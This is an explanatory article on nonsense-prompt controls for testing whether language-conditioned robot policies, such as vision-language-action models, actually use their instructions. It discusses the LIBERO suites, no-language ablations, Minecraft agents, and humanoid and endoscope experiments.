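# Nonsense-prompt controls in evaluating language-conditioned agents

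## What a nonsense-prompt control tests

A nonsense-prompt control is a test for agents that take instructions in words. The experimenter replaces the instruction with text that doesn't describe a task the agent could carry out, keeps everything else the same, and records what the agent does. Researchers use it mostly on robots, to find out whether a high success rate is evidence that the robot follows instructions.

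In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated robot arm that had learned to respond to the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm followed nearly the same path as before, grasped the salad dressing and went on to the basket. This example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The arm's earlier successes showed that it could see, reach, grasp and carry in a familiar scene, but not that it had used the instruction.

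### Policies, demonstrations and success predicates

A policy is a rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. It is language-conditioned if text is one of its inputs. The standard notation is π(a | o, ℓ), a probability distribution over actions a given an observation o (camera images and, usually, the robot's joint positions) and an instruction ℓ.

Many current robots run a kind of language-conditioned policy called a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that requires images and instructions as input and generates control commands directly, which excludes language models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. The standard design comes from *RT-2* (2023), in which a Google DeepMind team took vision-language models pretrained on images and text from the web and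 trained them further on robot data, with the robot's actions written as text. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as a possible action. Later models such as π0.5 and GR00T N1 generate continuous movements, but they also contain a pretrained vision-language model. People expect a VLA model to understand instructions because part of it could process English before it controlled an arm, but that ability doesn't guarantee that the words affect what the arm does.

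VLA models mostly learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task, usually by remote control, and the recordings supply observations paired with the actions that the person chose, each labelled with an instruction. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise the quantity that Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write, in slightly simplified notation, as

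E[ log π(a | o, ℓ) ],

an average over all the recorded actions. In plain words, the policy should make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. Nothing in this objective concerns where the right action comes from. A policy that works it out from the image alone gets the same credit as one that works it out from the sentence, and in much robot data the image is sufficient. As Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out, operators typically perform one task again and again in a fixed scene, so that a cabinet in view almost always goes with the instruction to open it.

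A benchmark scores an episode with a success predicate, a function that returns 1 if the world is in the goal state and 0 if it is not. The most common benchmark for VLA models is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. For the task of opening the top drawer of a cabinet and putting a bowl in it, the episode ends in success when Open(top drawer) and In(bowl, top drawer) are both true. The success rate is the share of episodes that end in success. The predicate depends only on the state of the drawer and the bowl, so it returns 1 regardless of why the robot put the bowl there.

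In a control run, the experimenter normally keeps the original task's predicate. The score is then original-task success, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task named in the original instruction, which it did not receive. A high score is good in an ordinary evaluation but bad here. A single predicate also does not record what the robot did in the other episodes. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) therefore evaluated the predicates of every task to identify which task, if any, the robot had completed.

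### What it means to ignore language

A policy ignores language in a scene if, for the observations that arise there,

π(a | o, ℓ) = π(a | o) for every instruction ℓ.

If a policy ignores its instructions, knowing the instruction doesn't help you predict the robot's action once you know what the robot sees. In statistical terms, action and instruction are conditionally independent given the observation. Lian and colleagues use an approximate version of this condition to describe a policy that has collapsed into reacting only to images.

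Whether a model ignores language can depend on the scene, so it makes little sense to ask the question in general. Xie and Alanwar tested one policy by replacing each episode's original instruction with one for a different task. The policy completed the requested task 98% of the time in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, and 0% of the time in scenes where the layout identified it.

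Success under the correct instruction cannot show that a policy uses the instruction. If every scene comes with its usual instruction, a policy that has memorised which task belongs to which scene will score the same as one that reads the instruction, and running more episodes will not separate them. The standard LIBERO evaluation has this problem. According to Zhou and colleagues, each test episode repeats the instruction, objects, visual setting and goal of a training task, with only small shifts in where the objects start. Lian and colleagues trained a model on images alone, and it succeeded in 99.6% of episodes on one part of LIBERO, compared with 98.8% with instructions.

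They also give an information-theoretic version of the argument. The information that actions carry about the instruction, beyond what the image v already reveals, is

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If ten instructions are equally common in one scene, that uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the scene always comes with the same instruction, the uncertainty is zero, so the left-hand side must also be zero, however well the policy can follow instructions. The formula therefore describes what the data can reveal, but not what the policy would do with pairings of scene and text that never occur in the data. The definition of ignoring language covers those pairings too, and testing them requires holding the scene fixed and changing the text.

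### Kinds of replacement text

The instruction can be changed in several ways. An unrelated sentence is grammatical but has no bearing on the scene. In *HumanoidToolBench*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) told a humanoid robot "The weather is nice today", and it carried on with its task. Gibberish, such as "fdsgfdsgsd", has no meaning. A blank instruction is an empty string. A generic command, such as Zhan and colleagues' "do something", calls for action without specifying which action.

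A valid swap replaces the instruction with one for another task that the robot could carry out in the same scene. For example, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Because a valid swap specifies a task, it is not strictly a nonsense prompt, but the results of nonsense prompts are hard to interpret without one.

Fei and colleagues' reasoning shows why testing with one kind of text is rarely enough. They rewrote LIBERO instructions in richer and more roundabout language and found that OpenVLA-OFT still did fairly well. Its success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, which they regard as a small drop. They considered three explanations: the model might be good at language, it might be picking out a few keywords, or it might hardly be using the text. Reworded instructions can't distinguish between these, because all three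 predict a high score. Blank instructions can at least test the first two, because an empty string contains neither meaning nor keywords. If a model still succeeds, it must be identifying the task from something other than the instruction.

It does not follow that the model would disregard a sentence if it had one. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, write the policy as a product,

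P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o),

where P(a | o) is the probability of an action given the scene alone and P(ℓ | a, o) is how well the instruction fits that action. The string "xxxx" fits every action equally badly. The second factor is then the same for all actions and drops out, which leaves the scene's usual behaviour. By this formula even a policy that reads perfectly would fetch the salad dressing when it receives gibberish, provided that salad dressing is what people normally want in that scene. One might prefer a robot that stops, or asks, but demonstrations of completed tasks contain no examples of stopping or asking.

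If a policy still has high success on the original task when given a nonsense prompt, the scene was enough for it to do the task, and its success with the proper instruction was no evidence that it follows instructions. This result doesn't distinguish a policy that ignores all text from one that follows any instruction it can read and otherwise does the usual task.

### Instruction sensitivity and instruction following

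Instruction sensitivity means any change in behaviour when the text changes, whether or not it is the right change. Instruction following means doing what the current instruction asks, even when the scene suggests something else. If success collapses under gibberish, the agent is sensitive to the text but does not necessarily follow instructions, because the unfamiliar input may simply have disrupted its behaviour.

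Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoded but Not in Control* that some policies are sensitive to an instruction without following it. They asked real robots for a different object from the usual one, with both objects visible and within reach. A robot running π0.5 picked up the usual object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. With GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. In simulation, random sentences lowered the success of both models, so the text did affect their behavior, even though it rarely determined which object the real robots took.

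A nonsense prompt can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a policy ignores language when it doesn't. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 in a hundred simulated scenes, each with a target and five objects of other kinds. The robot reached the original target in 74% of scenes when the instruction named it, and reached another visible object in 72% when the instruction named that one instead. By that measure, the policy followed the changed instructions about as well as the original ones. But with an empty instruction, the robot still reached for some object in every scene and lifted one in 64% of them. The instruction affected which object the robot reached for much more than whether it reached for one at all. In a scene with only one object to pick up, a nonsense prompt would therefore make such a policy appear to ignore language.

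Valid swaps therefore test instruction following more directly. Fang and colleagues score each swapped episode twice, as "faithful" if the robot does the task in the new instruction and as "biased" if it does the original training task. An episode can also be neither, for instance when the robot drops the object, and such errors in execution should not be mistaken for failures to follow the instruction.

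### The four LIBERO suites

What a nonsense prompt reveals depends on how much of the task a policy can infer from the scene, and LIBERO is useful here because its parts differ in this respect. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations by people steering the simulated arm. In the paper that introduced LIBERO, policies did no better with embeddings (numerical encodings) of full task descriptions than with embeddings of bare task identifiers, so the instructions could have been serving only as labels.

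Evaluations of VLA models generally use four suites of ten tasks each.

| Suite | What the ten tasks share | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Objects and their placement | The goal | Put the wine bottle on the rack |
| Object | Picking something up and putting it in a basket | The target and the objects around it | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| Spatial | The objects and the goal, a bowl on a plate | Where things are at the start | Move the bowl that is next to the ramekin |
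| Long | Several stages per task | Scenes, objects and goals | Put one mug on each of two plates |

In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists them, including opening the middle drawer, turning on the stove and pushing the plate to the front of the stove. A policy that cannot interpret the prompt cannot tell from the scene which task is requested. If it always performs the same task, it will be right about one time in ten, so the original-task success rate expected by chance under gibberish is 10%.

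In Object, a policy can recognise the task from the layout without the instruction, even though each scene contains six objects that the robot could pick up. Xie and Alanwar note that each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects. The policy has seen the ketchup's arrangement, for example, only in demonstrations of fetching ketchup.

Scenes in Spatial contain two identical black bowls, so a person new to the task would need the instruction to know which one to move. The instruction is redundant for the policy because each task has its own starting arrangement, and in training the policy always saw the same bowl moved to the plate from that arrangement.

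Long contains the multi-stage tasks, and Lian and colleagues group it with Spatial and Object as suites in which each scene corresponds to a single task. Goal assigns ten tasks to one layout, so Hou and Zhao (2026) overstate the problem in *LangGap* when they say that LIBERO assigns only one task to each layout and leaves the other objects and target locations unused. Their criticism does apply to most of the benchmark, though. A success rate averaged over all four suites therefore combines one suite in which the robot needs the instruction with three in which it can largely do without it.

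## Agents trained or run without instructions

A nonsense-prompt control tests a policy that was trained with proper instructions. An older way to check whether language matters is to withhold instructions during training as well as testing, and see how well the agent does. Researchers call this a no-language ablation. An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what it contributed.

Testing an agent that never received instructions shows how much of a benchmark can be solved without them, while a nonsense prompt shows what one particular policy does when it cannot understand its instruction. Work on video games added another comparison, in which the experimenter gives the same agent several meaningful prompts and checks whether its behaviour changes to match them.

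### Early no-language baselines

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, argued that random behaviour is too weak a baseline for a new agent, and that an agent using both images and language should also outperform versions of itself that receive only one of the two. They trained published navigation and question-answering models with the language input replaced by zeros. The networks kept their structure and size, so only the available information differed.

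In one task, an agent in a simulated kitchen had to approach the fridge, the garbage can or the microwave, depending on the question it was given. In familiar kitchens it succeeded 77.7% of the time with language and 35.6% without it, while random movement succeeded 2.2% of the time. An agent that navigates well but guesses among the three targets would be right about a third of the time, so 35.6% is roughly what one would expect if the agent needed language only to choose the target.

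Language made less difference on Room-to-Room, where an agent follows a written route through images of real homes. In homes new to the agent, the full model reached the destination in 19.6% of episodes and the no-language model in 16.6%. A model without images did better than either, at 22.1%. The gap between the full and no-language models depended on the training method. It was 3 points in these runs, where the agent saw only the correct route during training. It grew to 8.5 points (21.8% against 13.3%) when the agent followed its own choices during training and learned how to get back on course.

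In *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of test on simulated household chores. Each task comes with a goal, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", and step-by-step directions. Their no-language model completed 0.2% of the test tasks in both familiar and new rooms. They concluded that the tasks require both language and vision.

That may well be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because the models with instructions also failed at almost all the tasks. The one that did best in familiar rooms completed 4.0% of tasks there and 0.4% in new rooms. The new rooms had 1,529 test instructions, so it succeeded about six times, and the model without language succeeded about three times. People completed 91% of a sample of these tasks, so the tasks were feasible.

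Partial scores are more informative. To put a hot slice of potato on the counter, an agent must satisfy four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. On average, the no-language model met 5.0% of a task's conditions in familiar rooms and 6.6% in new ones, compared with 9.4% and 7.0% for the model that did best in familiar rooms. According to Shridhar and colleagues, the no-language model met these conditions by interacting with objects familiar from training.

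They also moved the agent through an expert demonstration up to a certain step and had it attempt only that step. The no-language model did surprisingly well. Its average score, which includes a penalty for taking longer than the expert, was 59% in familiar rooms, compared with 67–68% for models with language, and 30% in new rooms, compared with 45–46%. For heating something in familiar rooms, it scored 87% and the models with language 85%. Shridhar and colleagues attribute this to microwaves looking much alike and working the same way whatever the agent is holding. For walking to the next location, however, the no-language model scored 28% and the others 49–51%. An agent in the middle of a kitchen has many more sensible options than one standing at a microwave with a potato in its hand.

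A no-language baseline is more informative when the full model is competent. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, built a model that turns a sentence and an image into a map of where a robot arm should go, for example to the left of a bottle. The full model succeeded in 69% of test cases and the version without language in 4%. They inferred that their data requires language. This inference is much safer than the one from ALFRED, because the full model's 69% shows that the system could do the task.

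### When the scene gives the task away

By 2024 some researchers were designing their tests with this problem in mind. Google DeepMind's SIMA is an agent that uses a keyboard and mouse to follow written instructions in video games and other simulated worlds. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) describe SIMA and give the example of a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, where an agent could work out that it should cut the carrot without reading anything. They recommend using scenes that allow many different actions, and ideally testing several instructions from the same starting point.

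Many of the researchers' own tasks include distractor objects, and an episode counts as a failure as soon as the agent interacts with one, even if it would later have completed the task. In other tests, the researchers interrupt the agent with a new goal to see whether it switches.

Abi Raad and colleagues trained and evaluated an agent without language. On a set of tasks from the space exploration game No Man's Sky, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA and 60% for experienced human players. It did significantly worse than SIMA in all seven environments they tested. They conclude that SIMA uses language and that their tasks test whether it does.

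Both conclusions seem right on average, though the no-language agent's 11% is not negligible. The No Man's Sky tasks range from "walk forward" to using a visor to identify new animals, and an agent that wanders around will sometimes walk forward without being told to. The average doesn't show which tasks the no-language agent completed, so some of SIMA's successes may also have depended little on the instruction.

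### Comparing prompts in Minecraft

Minecraft players can walk, dig, chop trees or build as they like, so there is no single task for an agent to infer from the scene. Researchers have therefore measured how much of each activity an agent does under different prompts.

OpenAI's VPT learned to play Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video. In a preliminary experiment with language, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022) trained a version further on captioned videos, giving it the player's spoken commentary as text. They then tested seven prompts, each for 1,000 five-minute episodes. The prompts told the agent to explore, find water, collect seeds, chop wood, collect dirt, dig as far as possible or make a house.

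Behaviour mostly shifted towards what the prompt asked for. The agent travelled farthest when the prompt was about exploring or finding water, and it collected the most seeds, wood and dirt under the prompts that called for them. This is better evidence of instruction following than a drop in performance under gibberish would be, because disruption alone wouldn't make an agent collect more seeds when asked for seeds.

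In the crafting tests, by contrast, Baker and colleagues gave the agent a crafting window and materials and asked for a particular item, but the request had no significant effect on what it made. The agent tended to make whatever human players usually make next. If it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the prompt asked for a weaker wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway. The materials suggested the next step, much as the carrot and the knife do. Baker and colleagues also failed to get the agent to gather flowers or hunt, and they did not find the videos convincing evidence that the house prompt led to more house-building. A single agent could therefore follow one kind of instruction and disregard another.

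Comparing prompts only with each other doesn't show what the agent would do with no prompt. An agent prompted to look for water collects little wood, and Baker and colleagues suspect this is because there are no trees in water. Using the water prompt as the baseline therefore makes the wood prompt look more effective than it is.

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) compared STEVE-1, a version of VPT trained further to pursue goals given as text or short video clips, with a baseline VPT agent that takes no instructions. With the relevant text prompt, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as the baseline, and travelled 4.3 times as far. When the prompt was about something else, such as breaking a flower, STEVE-1 collected less wood than the baseline. An unrelated but meaningful prompt is therefore not a neutral control, because it gives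 the agent something else to do.

The large ratios need careful interpretation. STEVE-1's best text prompt for dirt yielded 26.7 blocks per episode, so a ratio of 75 means that the baseline agent collected well under one block. Each prompt had only ten episodes of two and a half minutes, although all prompts used the same ten starting worlds. The baseline was also a different model, without STEVE-1's extra training, so the comparison measures the combined effect of that training and the prompt.

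Lifshitz and colleagues report that even with a goal, their policy often fell back on its usual behaviour. Their remedy, which SIMA also uses, is called classifier-free guidance. At each step the policy computes its scores for the possible actions twice, once with the goal and once without, and combines them as

score = score with goal + λ · (score with goal − score without goal).

If the goal "get dirt" raises the score for digging from 1.0 to 1.5, then with λ = 6 the final score is 1.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 4.5. The formula amplifies any difference the goal makes. With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did with λ = 0. The goal therefore affected the policy even without guidance, but too weakly to overcome its default behavior.

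Lifshitz and colleagues removed the goal from STEVE-1's input 10% of the time during training to make the second computation meaningful. STEVE-1 was therefore trained to act without a goal, whereas most VLA models are not trained on the prompt "xxxx".

### Robot policies that learn from images alone

Lian and colleagues extended training without language to VLA models in January 2026, in the paper that introduced their method LangForce. They trained a standard architecture with the instructions hidden throughout and compared it with the same architecture trained normally. The table gives success rates in three experiments.

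| Test | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.7% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | near 0% |

In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the instructions seem to add almost nothing to average performance. The policy given instructions and the image-only policy differed by three points, which could easily be chance with 50 trials for each of the 24 tasks. The differences on some individual tasks were large, however. The image-only policy did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing it (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%).

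The LIBERO results fit the structure of the suites. The image-only policy scored close to the normal policy in every suite except Goal, where its score was almost exactly the 10% expected by chance.

In the third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained both policies on two large collections of real robot recordings and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different from the recordings. On the training data, the image-only policy had a prediction error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the normal policy. They call these errors comparable, though the image-only policy's error is more than 50% higher. In SimplerEnv, the image-only policy almost never succeeded.

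They regard this failure as the key evidence that VLA models learn a "vision shortcut", inferring the task from the image and ignoring the instruction. But the failure shows only that a policy with no access to language fails in unfamiliar scenes. The normal policy succeeded in 55.2% of episodes there, which suggests that having instructions, in training or at test time, helped. The RoboCasa and LIBERO results support the narrower claim that much of the training data allows this shortcut.

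### Why the instruction can become redundant

Lian and colleagues explain the shortcut with Bayes' rule. Start with the probability that an action a and an instruction ℓ occur together in a scene v. It can be written in two ways:

p(a, ℓ | v) = π(a | v, ℓ) · p(ℓ | v) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v).

Dividing by p(ℓ | v) gives

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · [ p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v) ].

Here p(a | v) is the vision-only policy, which gives how often each action occurs in the scene regardless of the instruction. The bracketed term is the factor by which the instruction raises or lowers an action's probability. Fang and colleagues use the same product but don't write out the denominator.

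Suppose that half the demonstrations in a scene put a bowl in a drawer and half put it on a stove. The instruction to use the drawer then has p(ℓ | v) = 0.5. If the arm carries the bowl towards the drawer, that must have been the instruction, so p(ℓ | a, v) = 1. The ratio p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v) is therefore 2, and the instruction raises the probability of that movement from 0.5 to 1. For a movement towards the stove the ratio is 0, so the instruction fully determines which of the two movements the arm makes.

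Now take a scene with a cabinet that people always open. The instruction to open it has p(ℓ | v) close to 1. Watching the arm can't make the instruction much more certain than it already was, so p(ℓ | a, v) is also close to 1 for practically every action in the data. The bracket is then about 1, and

π(a | v, ℓ) ≈ p(a | v).

When nearly all the demonstrations in a scene share one instruction, a policy given that instruction acts almost the same as a policy that sees only images. The vision-only policy is an average of the policies for each instruction, weighted by how often each instruction occurs in the scene. If one instruction accounts for 98% of the demonstrations, the probability of any action under that instruction differs from its vision-only probability by at most 0.02.

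The derivation applies only to the instruction that usually accompanies a scene. For an instruction that never occurs with the scene, p(ℓ | v) is zero and the formula divides by zero, so it cannot predict what a robot will do when asked, for example, to close the cabinet. The robot's response depends on what the network learned from other scenes. Lian and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that redundant instructions prevent a model from learning any further link between words and actions. Their normal policy was trained on all four LIBERO suites, three of which make the instruction redundant, but it still learned to use instructions where it needed them and scored 97.4% on Goal.

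They also tried to measure the collapse directly by testing how well the trained models could predict the instruction from the image in LIBERO Goal. The normal model's error was 8.51 nats per token (a token is a word or part of a word), and LangForce's was 9.47. They interpret the higher error as healthy uncertainty about the task. But if ten instructions are equally likely, a perfect predictor has an error of only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for the whole sentence. Errors above 8 nats per token mean that both models predicted the text badly, and they are little evidence of whether either model was overconfident about the task.

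*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) had already split a policy into a vision-only part and a language part, and blamed the low uncertainty about LIBERO instructions for poor instruction following. LangForce trains both parts together. It adds 64 trainable tokens that collect the information for choosing an action. In one pass these tokens come before the instruction and so have access only to the image, because each token can draw only on what precedes it. In the other pass they come after the instruction and have access to both. Training then rewards the model for increasing

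log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v),

which is the logarithm of the bracket above. The reward is high when the action reveals something about the instruction that the image did not.

LangForce raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The two-pass design without the new reward reached 61.3%, so the reward accounts for less than half of the gain. On a real robot arm trained with green, blue and yellow blocks, LangForce succeeded with an unfamiliar red block in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for the normal policy. This is a more direct sign of instruction following than the SimplerEnv average, though the numbers are small.

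### Removing language in training and at test time

If an agent trained and tested without instructions succeeds on a benchmark, the benchmark doesn't require them. Failure is weaker evidence that it does, since a better learner might have found cues in the scene that this one missed. Neither result shows how a policy trained with instructions uses them. Lian and colleagues' image-only policy succeeded on LIBERO Object, which proves that the images suffice there, but the normal policy might still have been using its instructions.

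A nonsense prompt tests the instruction-trained policy itself and requires no new training. If the policy still succeeds at the original task, the benchmark doesn't require the instruction. If it fails, that may only mean that the strange input disrupted the policy. An agent trained without instructions doesn't have this problem, because it is also tested without them.

The two methods often agree. When Xie and Alanwar gave unreadable instructions to a policy that had trained normally on all four LIBERO suites, it scored 10% on Goal, 82–86% on Spatial and 100% on Object, close to the image-only results. But the methods can give different results on Long. Lian and colleagues' image-only policy completed 86.0% of those episodes, so the suite can mostly be solved without instructions. Fei and colleagues, however, found that OpenVLA-OFT did significantly worse on Long when they blanked its instructions.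 They suggest that long tasks force a model to attend to language. The image-only result suggests instead that OpenVLA-OFT had come to depend on instructions that the tasks mostly don't require.

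## One fixed sentence given to a humanoid robot and to an endoscope

The simplest nonsense-prompt control gives a single nonsense sentence to a trained policy. Two research groups did this in October 2026. Jang and colleagues told a simulated humanoid robot that the weather was nice and counted how often it still completed its task. In *EndoVLA-OOV*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave altered text to a policy that steers an endoscope and measured how much its planned movements changed.

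### Breaking ice after a remark about the weather

In HumanoidToolBench, a Unitree G1 humanoid has to choose a tool from a table and use it. For the ice-breaking task, the table holds one suitable tool, such as a metal hammer, along with two unrelated objects and two blocks of ice. The instruction is "Pick the tool and break the ice blocks", and the robot has to identify the tool using its head camera. It succeeds if, within one minute, it hits both blocks hard enough to break them and scatter the fragments.

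The policy was GR00T N1.7. According to NVIDIA, its developer, one part of the model interprets the camera images and the instruction, and a second part uses that interpretation and the robot's current posture to turn random noise into motor commands. Jang and colleagues trained a separate copy for this test on 1,593 human demonstrations. About 600 showed a complete task, and the rest showed only a tool being picked up. They then ran 100 episodes with each of three prompts, all in the same ice-breaking scene.

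| Prompt | Success |
|---|---|
| "Pick the tool and break the ice blocks" (original) | 77% |
| "Break the ice blocks using a tool you pick" (paraphrase) | 70% |
| "The weather is nice today" (unrelated) | 84% |

These results don't establish that the remark about the weather made the robot better at breaking ice. The difference from the original instruction is seven episodes in a hundred, with a 95% interval of about −4 to +18 points, so the true difference could easily be zero or slightly negative. The 14-point gap between the weather sentence and the paraphrase is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest of three possible comparisons, and there was no obvious reason to expect it.

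For the control, the important result is that success stayed high with the weather sentence. It doesn't matter much whether the sentence helped or hurt a little.

This result still covers only one sentence in one scene. The hundred episodes repeat the same situation, presumably with different random noise in the policy, so they provide little evidence about other tables and tools. A different sentence might also have been more disruptive. When Jiang and colleagues used randomly generated sentences in place of a single fixed one, GR00T N1.7's success fell by almost half on LIBERO Spatial and Object, two suites where the task can be identified from the scene.

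### Comparing the arm movements

Jang and colleagues also checked whether the robot broke the ice in the same way under each prompt. For every successful episode, they averaged the angles of the right arm's seven joints at each moment, and separately averaged those of the right wrist's three joints. They chose these joints because the arm and wrist control the position and angle of the hand that holds the tool. They then rescaled the episodes to the same length and plotted the median across episodes, with a band containing the middle half of the values.

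The arm curves had broadly the same shape under all three prompts, and the wrist curves shared a pattern in the middle of the episode. With the weather sentence, however, the wrist angle began to fall earlier and returned closer to its starting value near the end. Jang and colleagues interpret the curves as evidence that the robot was carrying out its familiar task.

That seems right, but the comparison would miss many differences. If one joint bends ten degrees further and another ten degrees less, the average doesn't change. Rescaling the episodes removes differences in overall speed. The curves leave out the episodes in which a prompt was most likely to have disrupted the movement, because they include only successes. Any two ways of picking up a hammer and hitting ice with it will also look somewhat alike.

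The difference in the wrist curves may mean that the text affected the robot's behaviour, even though the robot still completed the task. Jang and colleagues give no statistical test of the difference, so it could also be chance.

### What the humanoid result implies about instructions

The robot usually broke the ice without being asked to, so Jang and colleagues conclude that the policy doesn't rely on the instruction to complete this task. They explain that each scene in the training data determines its task. Whenever there were ice blocks on the table in training, the task was to pick up a tool and, in the complete demonstrations, hit the ice with it. The shorter demonstrations were the opening parts of attempts at the full task, cut off once the tool was in the air.

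They add that a test of instruction following would need an instruction that conflicts with the scene. Given this caveat, their summary that the experiment suggests "weak instruction following despite high task success" looks too strong. They never asked the robot to do anything else, so the experiment can't show whether it would have obeyed such a request.

Results from another benchmark suggest that GR00T N1.7 can follow instructions when its training requires it. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, a separate team (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that NVIDIA had trained on LIBERO Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. When they replaced the instruction with that of another task, the robot did the new task in 96% of episodes, the same rate as with the original instructions. With a blank instruction or "xxx", it completed the original task in only 3–4% of episodes.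 The weather sentence's lack of effect on the humanoid therefore depends on what the model learned from its training scenes and is not a fixed property of the model.

### Three altered prompts for an endoscope

Ng and colleagues built a policy for a robotic endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera that doctors use to inspect the stomach. The policy is meant to let a doctor ask the robot, after a first scan, to bring a suspicious spot back into view. It is a version of π0.5 trained further to control the two motors that bend the tip. It learned six tasks. In three, the robot should keep a visible target in view, and in the other three it has to search for a target that is out of sight.

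To test the effect of the text, they took 2,012 images from 78 recorded episodes that the policy had not trained on. For each image, the policy predicted the next 20 steps, which is one second of movement. Each step consists of a speed for each of the two motors, so a prediction is a list of 40 numbers. They measured the distance between the prediction under the correct instruction, **a**, and the prediction under the altered text, **b**, as

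d = √[ (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₄₀ − b₄₀)² ].

Like GR00T N1.7, the policy produces actions from random noise, so two predictions can differ even when the instruction is the same. Ng and colleagues therefore used the same noise for every prediction. They also kept the image and the robot's state the same within each comparison, so any difference came from the text.

They tried the same three altered prompts on all six tasks. The first was blank. The second, "region suspicious oval white Tracking.", was a training instruction with its words in reverse order. The third was a new sentence, "Please look for the small bump near the antrum." The antrum is the part of the stomach near its exit. The table gives the average distance for each task, in the units of the motor commands.

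| Correct task | Blank | Fixed word shuffle | New sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the white oval region in view | 19.2 | 13.2 | 43.0 |
| Keep the small round nodule in view | 37.9 | 29.3 | 59.2 |
| Keep the orange lesion in view | 44.4 | 29.4 | 61.2 |
| Find the white oval region on the greater curvature | 29.7 | 26.1 | 33.1 |
| Find the small round nodule in the antrum | 43.4 | 35.9 | 58.1 |
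| Find the orange lesion on the lesser curvature | 50.9 | 38.6 | 54.4 |

The new sentence names a real target, so it is not nonsense. For the task of finding the nodule in the antrum, it is a correct instruction in unfamiliar words. Ng and colleagues treat it as a change of target for the other five tasks. The target clearly changes for the white region and the orange lesion, but less clearly for the task of keeping the nodule in view, because the small round target in their model stomach is the one in the antrum.

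Distance did not measure how wrong the instruction was. It was 58.1 when the sentence named the right target, but 33.1 for finding the white region, where the sentence named both the wrong target and the wrong part of the stomach. Ng and colleagues also swapped the six training instructions with one another. On images from the search for the nodule, the other five instructions changed the prediction by 28.8 to 48.6. Rewording the correct request therefore changed the planned movement more than replacing it with a familiar request for something else.

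A likely explanation is that the policy had trained on only six sentences, so any new one was unfamiliar. Ng and colleagues conclude that the content of the text influences the predicted actions. The text clearly influences them, since nothing else varied, but these distances can't separate the effect of a sentence's meaning from the effect of its unfamiliarity.

The shuffled words had the least effect, 13.2, on the task whose instruction they came from. This is expected if the policy responds to keywords and only slightly to their order, though a single shuffled string is weak evidence for that.

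In separate trials on stomach tissue, the researchers used a version of the policy trained on more data. They counted a target as found once it had stayed in view for five seconds. On one organ, the robot found the target in 9 of 10 trials with the standard instruction and 3 of 10 with a blank one. On another, it found the target in 9 of 10 trials with the standard instruction and 10 of 10 with correct but unfamiliar wording. The groups are small, and both the policy and the new sentences differed from those in the distance test. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a new phrasing harms performance just because it changes the predicted movements.

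The blank instruction had a far larger effect on the endoscope than the weather sentence had on the humanoid. The ice was in the humanoid's view from the start, but the endoscope's target was not, so the endoscope had less information when the instruction was missing.

### Success rates and action distances

A prompt can change a robot's speed, grip or route without changing its success rate, as the humanoid's wrist may illustrate. An unchanged success rate therefore does not prove that the text had no effect.

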